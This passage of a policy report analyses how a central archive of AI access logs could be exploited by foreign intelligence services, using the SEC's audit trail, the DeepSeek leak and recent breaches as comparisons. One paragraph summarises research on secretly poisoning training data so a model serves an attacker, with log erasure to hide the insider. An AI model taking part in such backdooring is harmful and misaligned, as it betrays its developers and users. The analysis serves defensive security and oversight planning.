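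Regulators still needed to recognize a customer who traded through several brokers, because someone might, for example, use one broker to push up a share price and another to sell. In SEC (2020), the commission therefore allowed the exchanges to replace Social Security numbers with codes. Each broker applies a mathematical function to the number and sends only the result to a separate part of the audit trail. That part converts the result into a second code, which the broker never sees, and attaches it to the customer's records. Every broker uses the same function, so a customer with accounts at three brokers ends up with one code.

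The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes a weakness that the Financial Information Forum, an industry group, found in the first step. That step uses SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Reversing the function is impractical, but there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so a thief could quickly hash them all on a modern computer and look up the stolen hashes in the resulting list. The group asked the operators to delete the hashes from the first step once they had produced the second codes.

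The exchanges replied that the system could not work without them, because when a broker next reported the same customer, the system would not recognize the result and would issue a new code. Regulators could then no longer connect the customer's trades. The exchanges keep the results in an isolated database, which a few approved staff may enter temporarily to fix operational problems. The SEC accepted this answer. The safety of the Social Security numbers therefore depends on the security of that database, because the hash alone would not protect them from someone who broke into it. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a revised method of producing the codes.

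The codes do not make customers fully anonymous either. A thief who knew the dates and sizes of a few of someone's trades might find the one code that matched them and then read all that customer's other trades. The New York Stock Exchange, writing for a group of exchanges, therefore went too far in claiming that the codes posed no cybersecurity or privacy risk. SIFMA objected that a regulator who had once identified the person behind a code could follow that person's trades indefinitely, without evidence of wrongdoing. The SEC relied on access restrictions and a log of every query to prevent such misuse.

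### The removal of names and addresses

In 2020 the SEC defended keeping names and addresses by comparing them to the contents of a phone book, but by February 2025 it had reversed its position. The SEC (2025) reasoned that criminals had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get the names from brokers when needed, though it conceded that this would take more time and manual work. One commissioner, Caroline Crenshaw, dissented (Global Relay, *SEC announces exemption for CAT personal information requirement*).

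The amount of extra work depends on where an investigator starts. An investigator who has found a suspicious trade can see which brokers hold accounts under that customer's code and ask any one of them for the name. Starting from a name is harder. The SEC admitted that the investigator might have to ask every broker whether that person had an account. An investigator who knows the person's Social Security number can instead use the search tool, which can still convert the number into the code.

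For companies, an investigator can sometimes look up the legal entity identifier, a standard code assigned to organizations, instead of asking a broker. But fewer than 1 percent of the 4.2 million American legal entities in the database had one, and only about a quarter of the 144,000 foreign ones did.

The advocacy group Better Markets opposed the January 2026 decision. It argued that the SEC would find it harder to identify lawbreakers, and that hackers could steal the same personal details from brokers or banks anyway. The first argument is right, as the SEC conceded. The second is weaker, because a broker's files show only the trades its customers made through that broker, whereas the audit trail with names would have shown a thief everyone's trades across all brokers. FINRA, which uses the data to police the markets, said it could oversee them effectively without names. Its view carries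 some weight, especially because it expected no direct savings from the change.

The exchanges have gone back to collecting some of the personal data through "blue sheets", electronic requests that brokers answer with details of trades and customers. The Financial Information Forum complained that the responses contained large amounts of personal data, including Social Security numbers in plain text. A thief who stole one response would get far less than from the central database, but regulators have to protect many more of these files than before.

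When investigators ask a broker for a name, the broker also learns which customer they are interested in. This seldom matters in securities cases, because the suspect is usually the customer rather than the broker. In an AI case, the suspects might be the developer's own executives. If an outside custodian held coded access logs and only the developer could match codes to names, investigators would have to ask the company to identify its own executives, and the request would warn them.

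Investigators may never recover a deleted trade, whereas they can still ask for a missing name. The operators originally had to keep data for six years. *Declawing The CAT* (2025), by Katten, a law firm that follows the system, reports that the SEC reduced this to five years in 2025. The SEC reduced it again, to three, in March 2026. The main reason was cost, but deletion also limits what an intruder could take, as it would have done at OPM. However, investigators who discover a fraud after four years may have to piece it together from whatever brokers have kept. They also wait longer for a complete picture of recent trading. The system used to produce a first reconstruction of each order by the following evening, but now it normally delivers only the final version, on the fifth day, unless a regulator asks for one sooner.

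### The audit trail at the end of 2026

The system was still running in December 2026, without names. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that when the SEC approved the plan, it expected the system to cost about $56 million a year. By 2025 the cost had passed $248 million, and cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would report to the SEC or a contractor it chose, sending much the same information as now, still without personal data, and Congress would fund the system. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the audit trail had been hard to run because 29 exchanges and other bodies own it, and that the new rule would let only authorized regulatory staff use the data. The public had 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, so no final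 decision was possible before 2027.

SIFMA, which had fought for years to keep personal data out of the system, supported direct SEC control. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, it blamed the existing arrangement for insular decisions and cost overruns. Its members evidently objected much less to the government holding a central record once the record no longer named their customers.

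## What a foreign intelligence service could learn from AI access logs

Unlike the securities audit trail in its present form, an AI access log would name the people in it and show which models they used and often why. Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a central archive of such logs, so its value to a foreign intelligence service must mostly be inferred from what the entries contain and what spies have already tried to learn about AI developers.

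### Names, roles and approvers

A spy who wants a model's weights needs the help or the password of someone with access to them. If 50 of a developer's 5,000 employees have such access, an access log could give the spy their names. A recruiter who instead chose employees at random would have to approach about 100 of them to find one with access, and any of the others might report him.

Job titles are often public, but they are a poor guide to permissions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on how attackers might secretly modify AI models, notes that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to weights and training data but are less visible than executives. An access log would show who opened the weights every day, whatever their title.

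The approver may be a better target than the user. In the invented entry, R. Halloran let J. Marsden use the unreleased model K-7 without safeguards, so a spy who controlled Halloran's account might be able to approve his own session. The spy could also use Halloran's name in a phishing message, which tricks the recipient into giving up a password or running malware. Hackers linked to China have already impersonated former US officials and an Anthropic employee to approach American policy researchers, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A fake message from Halloran that mentioned K-7 and the 14 May session would be harder for Marsden to doubt than an invitation from a stranger.

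Logs will probably still identify people even as AI agents do more of the work. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators should be able to trace every consequential action by an agent to a human. If developers follow this advice, someone who stole the logs could also see which employees had delegated which tasks to agents.

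### Times, volumes and model versions

Marsden's session lasted 165 minutes and contained 212 prompts, or about one every 47 seconds. Few people could write questions and read the answers at that speed for almost three hours, so a thief might guess that Marsden had automated part of the test. Months of entries would show his usual hours and the weeks when he worked late. A surge in a whole team's use might mean a release was close, and a sudden stop might mean the team had finished or someone had canceled the project.

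A foreign government would learn from the model version that K-7 existed. It could also learn how far the developer's internal models were ahead of its products. If the two previous models each appeared in the log eight months before their release, and K-7 first appeared in January, the government could expect K-7's release around September. It would then know roughly how long it had to prepare its own networks for attackers who used the model. With logs from several developers, it could also see which was ahead and whether the gap was closing.

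### Safeguard settings

The safeguards field shows which people can use a model for restricted work, such as writing attack software or designing experiments with dangerous viruses. Without the log, a spy might have to break into many accounts before finding one with the cyber filter off. If he took over Marsden's account, he might be able to have K-7 write attack software for him until someone noticed. He would not need to smuggle out the weights, which are very large files, or find the computers to run them.

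A foreign intelligence service could use the same field to identify people in secret government work. Someone at a health agency who regularly used a model without its biological safeguards might be studying how to defend against biological weapons, even if the agency had never disclosed such research.

### Stated purposes and prompts

According to Marsden's entry, K-7 found two possible flaws in pump-control software, and the output is in restricted storage. A thief who read this short entry would learn that the software probably had flaws its maker had not yet fixed, and where the developer kept the details. A full transcript might describe the flaws and include K-7's instructions for exploiting them. The thief could use this information until the maker issued a patch and the pump operators installed it.

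Prompts can also reveal plans. In October 2026 prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding an audio recorder in one of the company's conference rooms. The complaint cites chatbot prompts about building such a device, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that he used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. A court may reject these allegations, but investigators could evidently build part of their case from one man's questions to software. A spy who obtained a government team's prompts could try to reconstruct its plans in the same way.

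Some of the users will work for governments. In a letter to investors quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), Anthropic's founders list cybersecurity and "intelligence collection" among the areas where the company works with the US government and its allies. A foreign service could learn from an intelligence analyst's questions what the agency is interested in and what it does not yet know. It is unclear how much of this work would appear in an access log, because analysts may use ordinary versions of the models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. A log limited to privileged access would exclude nearly all of that use, but a custodian that widened its rules to include it would collect far more information about government business.

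A foreign intelligence service that stole full outputs could also pass them to AI companies for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said that AI companies based in China were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies accused companies rather than intelligence services. Stolen transcripts from unreleased models would contain outputs that no ordinary customer could obtain.

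### How metadata alone could reveal a project

In a hypothetical log that records neither purposes nor prompts, six people from one American defense agency first appear on Monday, 1 June, all with the same approver. They use K-7 with its cyber filter off and its biological filter on. They work from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. Washington time every weekday for three weeks and stop on 19 June.

A Chinese intelligence officer could infer a lot from these entries. The shared approver and start date suggest a team with a single task. The team presumably needed something released models could not do, and the filter settings suggest it concerned computer security. The sudden stop suggests a deadline. In June, 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Washington is 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. in Beijing, so the team may have been studying systems that people in Chinese offices were using at the time.

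The same entries could also mean that the six people were testing their own agency's network at night to avoid disturbing their colleagues. Suppose the archive contains 200 groups of government users, five of which are preparing operations against foreign networks. The pattern fits four of those five and six of the other 195. A group that fits the pattern then has a 40 percent chance of being one that is preparing an operation, compared with 2.5 percent for a group chosen at random.

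That would be enough for China to search its networks for intruders who entered in June and to watch for the six names in visa applications. It could also match the names against stolen staff records. If three of the six turned out to be specialists in Chinese power grids, the innocent explanation would become much less likely, even though the officer would not have read any prompts.

### Three kinds of log ranked by value

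A log of full prompts and outputs would be the most useful to a thief, followed by metadata with stated purposes and then metadata alone.

| Kind of log | What a thief would learn about the team |
|---|---|
| Full prompts and outputs | Its aim, its methods, any flaws it found and the attack software the model wrote |
| Metadata with stated purposes | Its aim and perhaps its target, if the team described them accurately |
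| Metadata only | That six named people had a cyber project with a deadline, which might be attack or defense |

The stated purpose in a log entry is short but adds a lot of information. The Chinese officer would have learned from "test the agency's own payroll network" that he had nothing to fear, and from "map control systems at Chinese ports" where to look.

Full transcripts are harder to steal unnoticed than metadata because they are much larger. A million sessions might take up 200 megabytes as metadata, at 200 bytes each, and a terabyte as transcripts, at one megabyte each. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, an intruder could copy the metadata in 16 seconds but would need about 22 hours for the transcripts. An alarm for large transfers could stop the theft of the transcripts but might easily miss the theft of the metadata.

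Until recently, the size of such a collection would also have limited what a thief could do with it. Freedom Bunker summarizes an argument by Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's defense ministry, that surveillance used to depend on how many people a state could pay to read what it collected. East Germany's secret police had records on one in three citizens but too few staff to read them all. Randall thinks AI has removed this limit. A foreign service could have a model read a million stolen transcripts and pick out those that mention, say, unrepaired software flaws. The model would miss some and misread others, but the service could check its selection by hand.

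### Leaks of AI usage records

Outsiders have already been able to reach records of AI use. In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, whose models had just become widely known. Wiz's researchers listed about 30 publicly reachable DeepSeek internet addresses. Most looked harmless, but two had unusual open ports that led to a database with no password. The researchers found the database within minutes and could send it commands from a web browser.

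One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, request times, and API keys, which are secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service. A thief could have read what people had asked and might have used the keys to pose as a customer or an internal program. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able to retrieve passwords and files from the server, depending on its settings. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database.

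Wiz sells protection against this sort of mistake, so it benefits from the publicity. Fortune (2025) attributes the discovery to Wiz and does not describe an independent check. But Wiz published the addresses, the ports and the name of the table, so its account is specific enough to take seriously. The account does not establish whether anyone else had found the database first. The entries concerned general use of DeepSeek's services rather than privileged access, so the case is better evidence of how easily usage records can be exposed than of what an access log would contain.

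The exposed table appears to have held technical logs, which engineers keep to monitor a service and fix faults. Such logs can create an archive of chats without anyone planning one. A developer or custodian that guarded the official access log might still leave similar information in a forgotten database of this kind.

Foreign states can also get user records by paying a technology company's employees. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* cites one such case, which did not involve AI. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was found guilty in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users connected with critics of the kingdom and received hundreds of thousands of dollars.

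### Foreign espionage against AI developers

Foreign states and people working for them have sought AI developers' secrets. The best evidence is from January 2026, when, according to Mint, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about the company's AI and giving them to China.

The Alfozan case is more recent and less certain. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder around 30 September in a room where executives often discussed unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with governments. It was plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 but had no authority to enter the room. An access log would contain clues to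 some of the same matters, since it shows which unreleased models exist and which officials use them.

Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If true, these allegations would make it more likely that he was working for the Saudi state. But his lawyer told reporters that the allegations were out of character, and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording law and had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

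Other spies have tried to learn about AI through people outside the developers. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*, a Ukrainian-language report on the campaign that DiMolfetta describes, says that in February 2026 the hackers created a false account in the name of an Anthropic manager. They wrote to an analyst at an American think tank, ostensibly for feedback on the military integration of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and then tried to steal the analyst's login details. The security company Proofpoint, which discovered the campaign, believes that the Chinese government supports the group but has found no confirmed breach. The subject may have been only bait. If the hackers did want to know how the American military uses Claude, they could learn part of this directly from an access log that included military users.

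The US government and AI developers both take the threat seriously. FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities when he announced Alfozan's arrest. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited former US intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Financial Times report. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building where its most advanced AI team works.

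Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it told investors that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more attempts. Anthropic was reporting something that had already happened, whereas companies also have good legal reasons to disclose risks that are merely conceivable. It did not say who the applicants worked for. It also warned that states or competitors might pressure employees after they were hired.

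OpenAI trains its staff to recognize such approaches. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint describes one of the company's training scenarios, in which a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is also a parent, and begins to ask about work. The article does not report that this has happened. An access log would help a real spy choose which parent to approach. Randy Watt, who runs a company that assesses security threats, told the Journal that one arrest meant there were half a dozen more spies at large. He offered no evidence for that number, and his company profits from such fears.

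As far as is publicly known, the spies in these cases did not seek access logs. The cases show that states want to know what AI developers are building, who works for them and how governments use the results. It is a fairly safe inference that an access log would help them find out.

### Altered and erased entries

An intruder could also do harm by changing or deleting log entries. Wiz concluded that anyone who found DeepSeek's database had full control of it, which would normally include the power to do both, though Wiz's researchers did not try.

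A foreign service could use that power to protect an agent. Banerjee and Aarne describe how an attacker might poison the data used in the later stages of training so that the finished model secretly serves someone else. Since most of these data are private, the attacker would usually need an insider's help. An access log might be the best record of who had opened the files. If the service erased the agent's sessions, investigators who later discovered the poisoning would not know whom to question. Partly for this reason, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep tamper-proof logs.

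The service could also frame an honest employee. If it added a false entry recording that Marsden had copied the weights of K-7 at midnight, the developer would probably suspend him while it investigated. A capable engineer would lose months of work, and his colleagues might become reluctant to test dangerous capabilities. Even an intruder who changed nothing could cause some of this harm, because once a custodian learned that someone had been able to edit the archive, a guilty user could claim that the entries against him were false.

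A service that wanted to keep reading the archive would have reason not to alter it. Each altered entry might contradict the developer's own copy, and a reviewer who noticed would start looking for an intruder. Tampering therefore seems most likely when the service has something urgent to hide or can change both copies. No case of either kind involving AI access logs is publicly known.

### Whether the archive would be a prime target

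Calling a central archive of access logs a "prime target" implies that a foreign service would attack it before most other things it could steal. The main argument for this is that the archive would combine records from different developers. If the six-person team had used models from three developers, with two people using each developer's models, none of the developers could have seen that six people from one agency had started work on the same day, but the archive would show it. AI researchers also change employers often, and a thief could use the archive to follow them from one company to another.

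Information about the people in the logs would remain useful longer than information about models or software flaws. Model versions go out of date within a year or two, and a flaw loses much of its value once it is fixed. But a researcher who tests unreleased models at 28 may run a laboratory or advise a government at 45. A foreign service that had stolen her early log entries would know what she had worked on and with whom, as the thieves of the OPM files know about the early careers of people who have since become senior officials.

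Model weights and source code, however, are worth more to a state that can use them. With the weights, it could run the model itself, without safeguards and for as long as it liked. A log could only help it find someone with access to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that even powerful states have finite resources and few zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. A service with one good zero-day would probably use it to steal the weights. But it might not need one to enter a badly protected log archive, since the intruders at OPM got in with a contractor's password. A state without enough computing power to run a frontier model might also prefer the log.

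AI access logs could reveal who has access to model weights and who may turn off safeguards, which public profiles rarely show. A spy can already find hundreds of AI researchers' names without breaking into anything, because researchers publish papers and list their employers online. But government users may have no public profile at all. The log would therefore add more about little-known engineers and officials than about famous scientists.

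Developers already hold the same logs, often in more detail. Anthropic (2026) publishes reports on how hostile groups have used its services, so its investigators can presumably read at least some usage records. According to Freedom Bunker, it also keeps consumers' chats for five years if those consumers let it train on their chats. A spy who wanted information about one company's models could attack that company and get more than the archive holds. He would need the archive only if he wanted information about several companies at once, or if it was easier to break into.

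Whether the phrase is fair therefore depends on what the custodian stores. It would fit an archive of full transcripts from several developers, which would contain software flaws, attack methods and government secrets that a thief could use at once. Metadata with stated purposes would probably rank below the weights as a target but above most government databases, especially for a service that wanted to find American cyber projects. Metadata alone would be worth stealing if the theft were easy, but a service with limited resources would have better targets to try first.

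## Whether one central archive is riskier than several holders

A thief would gain more by breaching a central archive of five AI developers' access logs than by breaching one developer, but leaving the logs with the developers gives thieves five places to break into. Whether central custody raises the expected loss depends on how quickly the harm grows with the size of a theft and how often each holder suffers a breach. The simple model below combines these two factors, using illustrative inputs because nobody has measured them for access logs.

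### A model of the expected loss

Suppose that stealing m records does harm equal to c·m^a, where c sets the unit, such as dollars, and a describes how harm grows with the size of the theft. Doubling the number of stolen records doubles the harm if a is 1 and more than doubles it if a is above 1. Suppose also that each holder has a yearly chance p of a breach, and that an intruder takes every record the holder has.

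A single custodian with all N records has an expected yearly loss of p·c·N^a. If k holders have N/k records each, their combined expected loss is k·p·c·(N/k)^a, or p·c·N^a·k^(1−a). Splitting the records therefore multiplies the expected loss by k^(1−a), provided that losses from separate breaches add up.

With 10,000 log entries, c at $1, a at 1.5 and p at 5 percent, the theft of the whole archive would do $1 million of harm, so the expected loss is $50,000 a year. If five developers each kept 2,000 entries, one theft would do about $89,000 of harm, and their expected losses would total about $22,400 a year, or 45 percent of the archive's. A central custodian would have a lower expected loss than the developers combined only if it were less than 45 percent as likely as each of them to suffer a breach. The table shows how much this threshold depends on a.

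| Exponent a | Expected loss with five holders, compared with one | Central custodian's break-even chance of a breach, if each developer's is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 138% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 1.2 | 72% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.0% |

When a is 1, splitting the archive doesn't change the average loss, but it makes losses smaller and more frequent. In a given year, five developers have a 23 percent chance of at least one breach and almost no chance of losing everything at once, while the central custodian has a 5 percent chance of losing everything.

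### Whether the exponent is above 1

Linkage is the main reason to think that a is above 1. A thief with 10,000 entries can compare about 50 million pairs. If the same entries were split evenly among five archives, only about 10 million of those pairs would have both entries in the same archive. If all the harm came from matching pairs, a would be close to 2. The true figure should be lower because a thief would learn nothing from most pairs. But some pairs matter a great deal. The six officials in the earlier example, who used models from three developers, would look like a team only to someone with all three logs.

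A more complete set of records can have the same effect. At the invented embassy, a missing file was much stronger evidence of undercover work when the stolen records covered 95 percent of the real diplomats than when they covered 80 percent, so the last records stolen were worth more than the earlier ones.

For recruitment, the exponent a could be below 1. A foreign service that has ten recruiters and wants one engineer with access to model weights gains little from the thousandth name on its list. Splitting the records would then increase the expected loss, because each small theft would already provide enough names. The exponent probably differs between uses of the log. For an archive that includes government users, it is more likely above 1 than below, though the value of 1.5 is a guess.

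### Breaches that reach several holders

The 45 percent figure also assumes that an attacker who breaches two developers gains nothing by combining the stolen data, which is unrealistic for an intelligence service. Within a single year the assumption makes little difference, because two breaches in the same year would be rare. If one service carried out every breach and pooled the results, splitting would reduce the loss to 48 percent instead of 45.

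Pooling matters much more over 20 years. Each developer would have a 64 percent chance of at least one breach, and the service would probably obtain three or four of the five logs. If the records stayed in storage and kept their value throughout, the expected loss would be 84 percent of the loss from a central archive, so splitting the records would lose most of its advantage.

Developers can also lose their logs together if they depend on the same supplier, as the state courts did when hackers attacked Thomson Reuters. If a fraction f of each developer's breaches opens all the logs at once, splitting multiplies the expected loss by f + (1−f)·k^(1−a). The expected loss then rises from 45 percent of a single archive's to 56 percent if one breach in five is of this kind, and to 72 percent if one in two is. Splitting still helps as long as some breaches stay separate, but it helps less when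 all five holders use the same cloud company and login software.

### The risk from a second copy

So far the comparison has been between one archive and five. A developer that deposited its log with the state would probably keep its own copy, since it needs the log for security. Suppose the developer has a 5 percent yearly chance of a breach and the state archive has 8 percent. If the two are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or 12.6 percent, which is about two and a half times the chance without the deposit.

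The 45 percent threshold applies only if developers delete their own logs after handing them over. If they keep copies, central custody always increases the expected loss from espionage, even with an excellent custodian. The five developers in the first example had a combined expected loss of about $22,400 a year, and a central copy with only a 1 percent chance of a breach would add almost $10,000 to that. Supporters of central custody therefore have to show that the oversight it makes possible is worth the increase.

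Small yearly risks also accumulate.

| Yearly chance of a theft | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 12.6% | 49% | 74% | 93% |

These figures assume that the risk stays the same each year. A custodian might improve its defenses after a breach, but attackers might also improve their methods. A custodian that never deleted anything would also have more records to lose in the twentieth year than in the first.

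Encrypted records may not stay unreadable for decades. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US authorities called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes the worry that foreign services already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. For an archive meant to last decades, the theft of encrypted files should therefore count as at least a partial loss.

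### How often government systems suffer breaches

Federal statistics give only a rough idea of p. The White House budget office reported that federal agencies recorded 32,211 security incidents in fiscal year 2023 and classed 11 of them as major. Most of the important systems belong to the 24 largest agencies. If each of these agencies had 47 major systems, as OPM did in 2014, 11 major incidents would amount to about 1 percent per system per year.

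That is probably too low for an archive that foreign services want, because they do not choose targets at random. The count also leaves out breaches nobody had discovered yet. Hackers were reading the bank regulator's email by the summer of 2023, but the agency did not find out until 2025.

The background-investigation files suggest a higher rate. There was one known theft in about 22 years, or 4.5 percent a year, counting from 2005, when the Defense Department handed its investigations to OPM, to the end of 2026. Because this estimate rests on a single event, it is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 percent to 25 percent. It is also biased upward, because the theft is the reason anyone studies these files.

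Audits have found security weaknesses at many agencies. The Government Accountability Office found that inspectors general had rated the security programs of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies as effective in fiscal year 2020. In 2024 it reported that agencies had not yet carried out 567 of the 1,610 cybersecurity recommendations it had made since 2010. A new custodian for access logs could start with better systems, but it would recruit from the same workforce and work under similar budget rules.

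The agencies that help others defend themselves were also in disorder by late 2026. CISA had lost staff to job cuts and gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that the White House was reorganizing its cyber operations and policy after a change of leadership.

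### The intrusion at the CIA and ODNI

A breach of a system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, became public in November 2026. Analysts use the system to study unclassified material such as news, social media, satellite images and commercial data. The New York Times article *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the breach also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

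*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said the exposure was limited and did not involve classified networks. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*, the intrusion reportedly happened several weeks before it became public. Officials have not said how the intruders got in or whether they took anything.

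The case is a close parallel to an AI access log, since both kinds of system can record what government analysts are trying to find out. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that someone who could see the analysts' searches would learn about American intelligence priorities and blind spots without opening a classified file. It is not known whether the intruders saw any searches, but his reasoning would apply equally to a log of what analysts had used unreleased AI models for.

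The breach also matters for choosing who holds the logs. Jay Clayton, whose task force will recommend how to oversee frontier AI, also heads ODNI. If the task force favored central custody, ODNI would be an obvious candidate to hold the access logs, but it has now had trouble protecting a similar system. In ODNI's defense, Bernstein pointed out that open-source systems are hard to secure because they must stay connected to the public internet. An archive of access logs would need far fewer connections.

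### The evidence against China

The first New York Times report, on 24 November, said investigators did not know who was responsible. Two of its sources thought early signs, including the use of the AI hacking tool Artex, pointed to China. On 4 December the newspaper reported that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several recent intrusions, including those at the CIA and FBI. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes that passage.

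LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian-language summary of that report, explains that American specialists relied on the hours when the hackers were active and the kinds of network they chose. Neither clue is strong, because hackers can work at misleading hours and almost any foreign service would like to get into the CIA. The use of Artex is even weaker evidence, since anyone could download it.

The FBI issued an advisory on Artex dated 13 November, but it neither connected the tool to the breaches at US agencies nor blamed China for them, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Microsoft had reported that a China-aligned group used Artex against hundreds of organizations, but that does not show that the same group attacked the agencies. Reuters could not verify the New York Times report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.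 The Jerusalem Post's headline calls the affected systems classified, which contradicts every detailed account of the CIA breach.

China is the most likely culprit, because the officials may have had evidence they did not describe to reporters. But the officials spoke anonymously, and no US agency has publicly accused China.

### What AI-assisted attacks change

Artex users type a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands, look for weaknesses and act on what they find. The tool has no AI model of its own and connects to outside ones, usually cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) traces it to a developer known as "Autumn-27", who released it in July 2026 for authorized security testing. He withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

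In some intrusions, attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The second intruder at OPM took about seven weeks to get from a contractor's login to the mainframe. A custodian that reviews its alerts once a day might have caught the OPM intruder, but it could easily miss one who gains access within three hours.

The FBI notes that the tool generates a lot of noisy traffic, and that security software blocked attempts to move to the servers that control a network's accounts. The tool typically bombards targets with attempts to exploit known, unrepaired flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. A holder that repairs flaws quickly and reacts automatically to alarms should therefore be in less danger than one that does neither, whether it is a company or a government.

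If AI doubled every holder's chance of a breach, the expected losses would double under both arrangements and the 45 percent ratio would stay the same. The comparison changes only if AI affects some holders more than others or makes joint breaches more common. The second effect seems likely, because attackers who once had to choose one developer could now try all five at the same time. LB.ua reports that attackers used Artex against more than 200 organizations. Officials and experts found it unusual that so many recent attacks had succeeded in different places at once.

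Shared suppliers make this easier. The FBI describes one attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organizations' accounts. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes attempted sign-ins, so the attackers may have entered far fewer accounts. Groups without Artex also attack many targets together. *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FBI disabled tools a China-linked group had used to target NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and four other federal bodies. This shows the range of the group's interests, but the targeted bodies did not necessarily lose data.

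A central archive would need some kind of portal to receive logs from five developers, which would add a weak point. The FBI warns that Artex is particularly good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services, and the intruder at the chemical-security system got in through a device at the edge of the network.

### Security at the AI developers

The developers are also poorly prepared for state hackers. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. According to ProtoThema, a company at that level can probably withstand conventional attacks but is still vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the Financial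 Times that this was well below what they needed against China.

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, so the rating may miss defenses that the company keeps secret. But Anthropic itself acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Its admission is better evidence than an outside rating because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness.

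RAND's scale covers the protection of model weights. Access logs could be less secure, because developers tend to treat the weights as their most valuable asset and more systems need to write to a log. Developers may also send usage data to outside companies. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that a hacker had broken into Mixpanel, which it used to analyze traffic on its website for developers, and had exported data on some OpenAI customers. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no chats or passwords. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

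DeepSeek's open database, the recorder at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face involved different weaknesses, and none was a theft of privileged-access logs from a frontier developer. No such theft is publicly known, but developers seldom have to disclose one, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence about p.

The available evidence does not support a precise ranking. Both the agencies and the developers appear vulnerable to a determined state, and the same foreign services would attack both. There is no sign that a typical government custodian would be less than half as likely as a frontier developer to lose its records, which is roughly what the model requires when a is 1.5.

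### Telephone records after 2015

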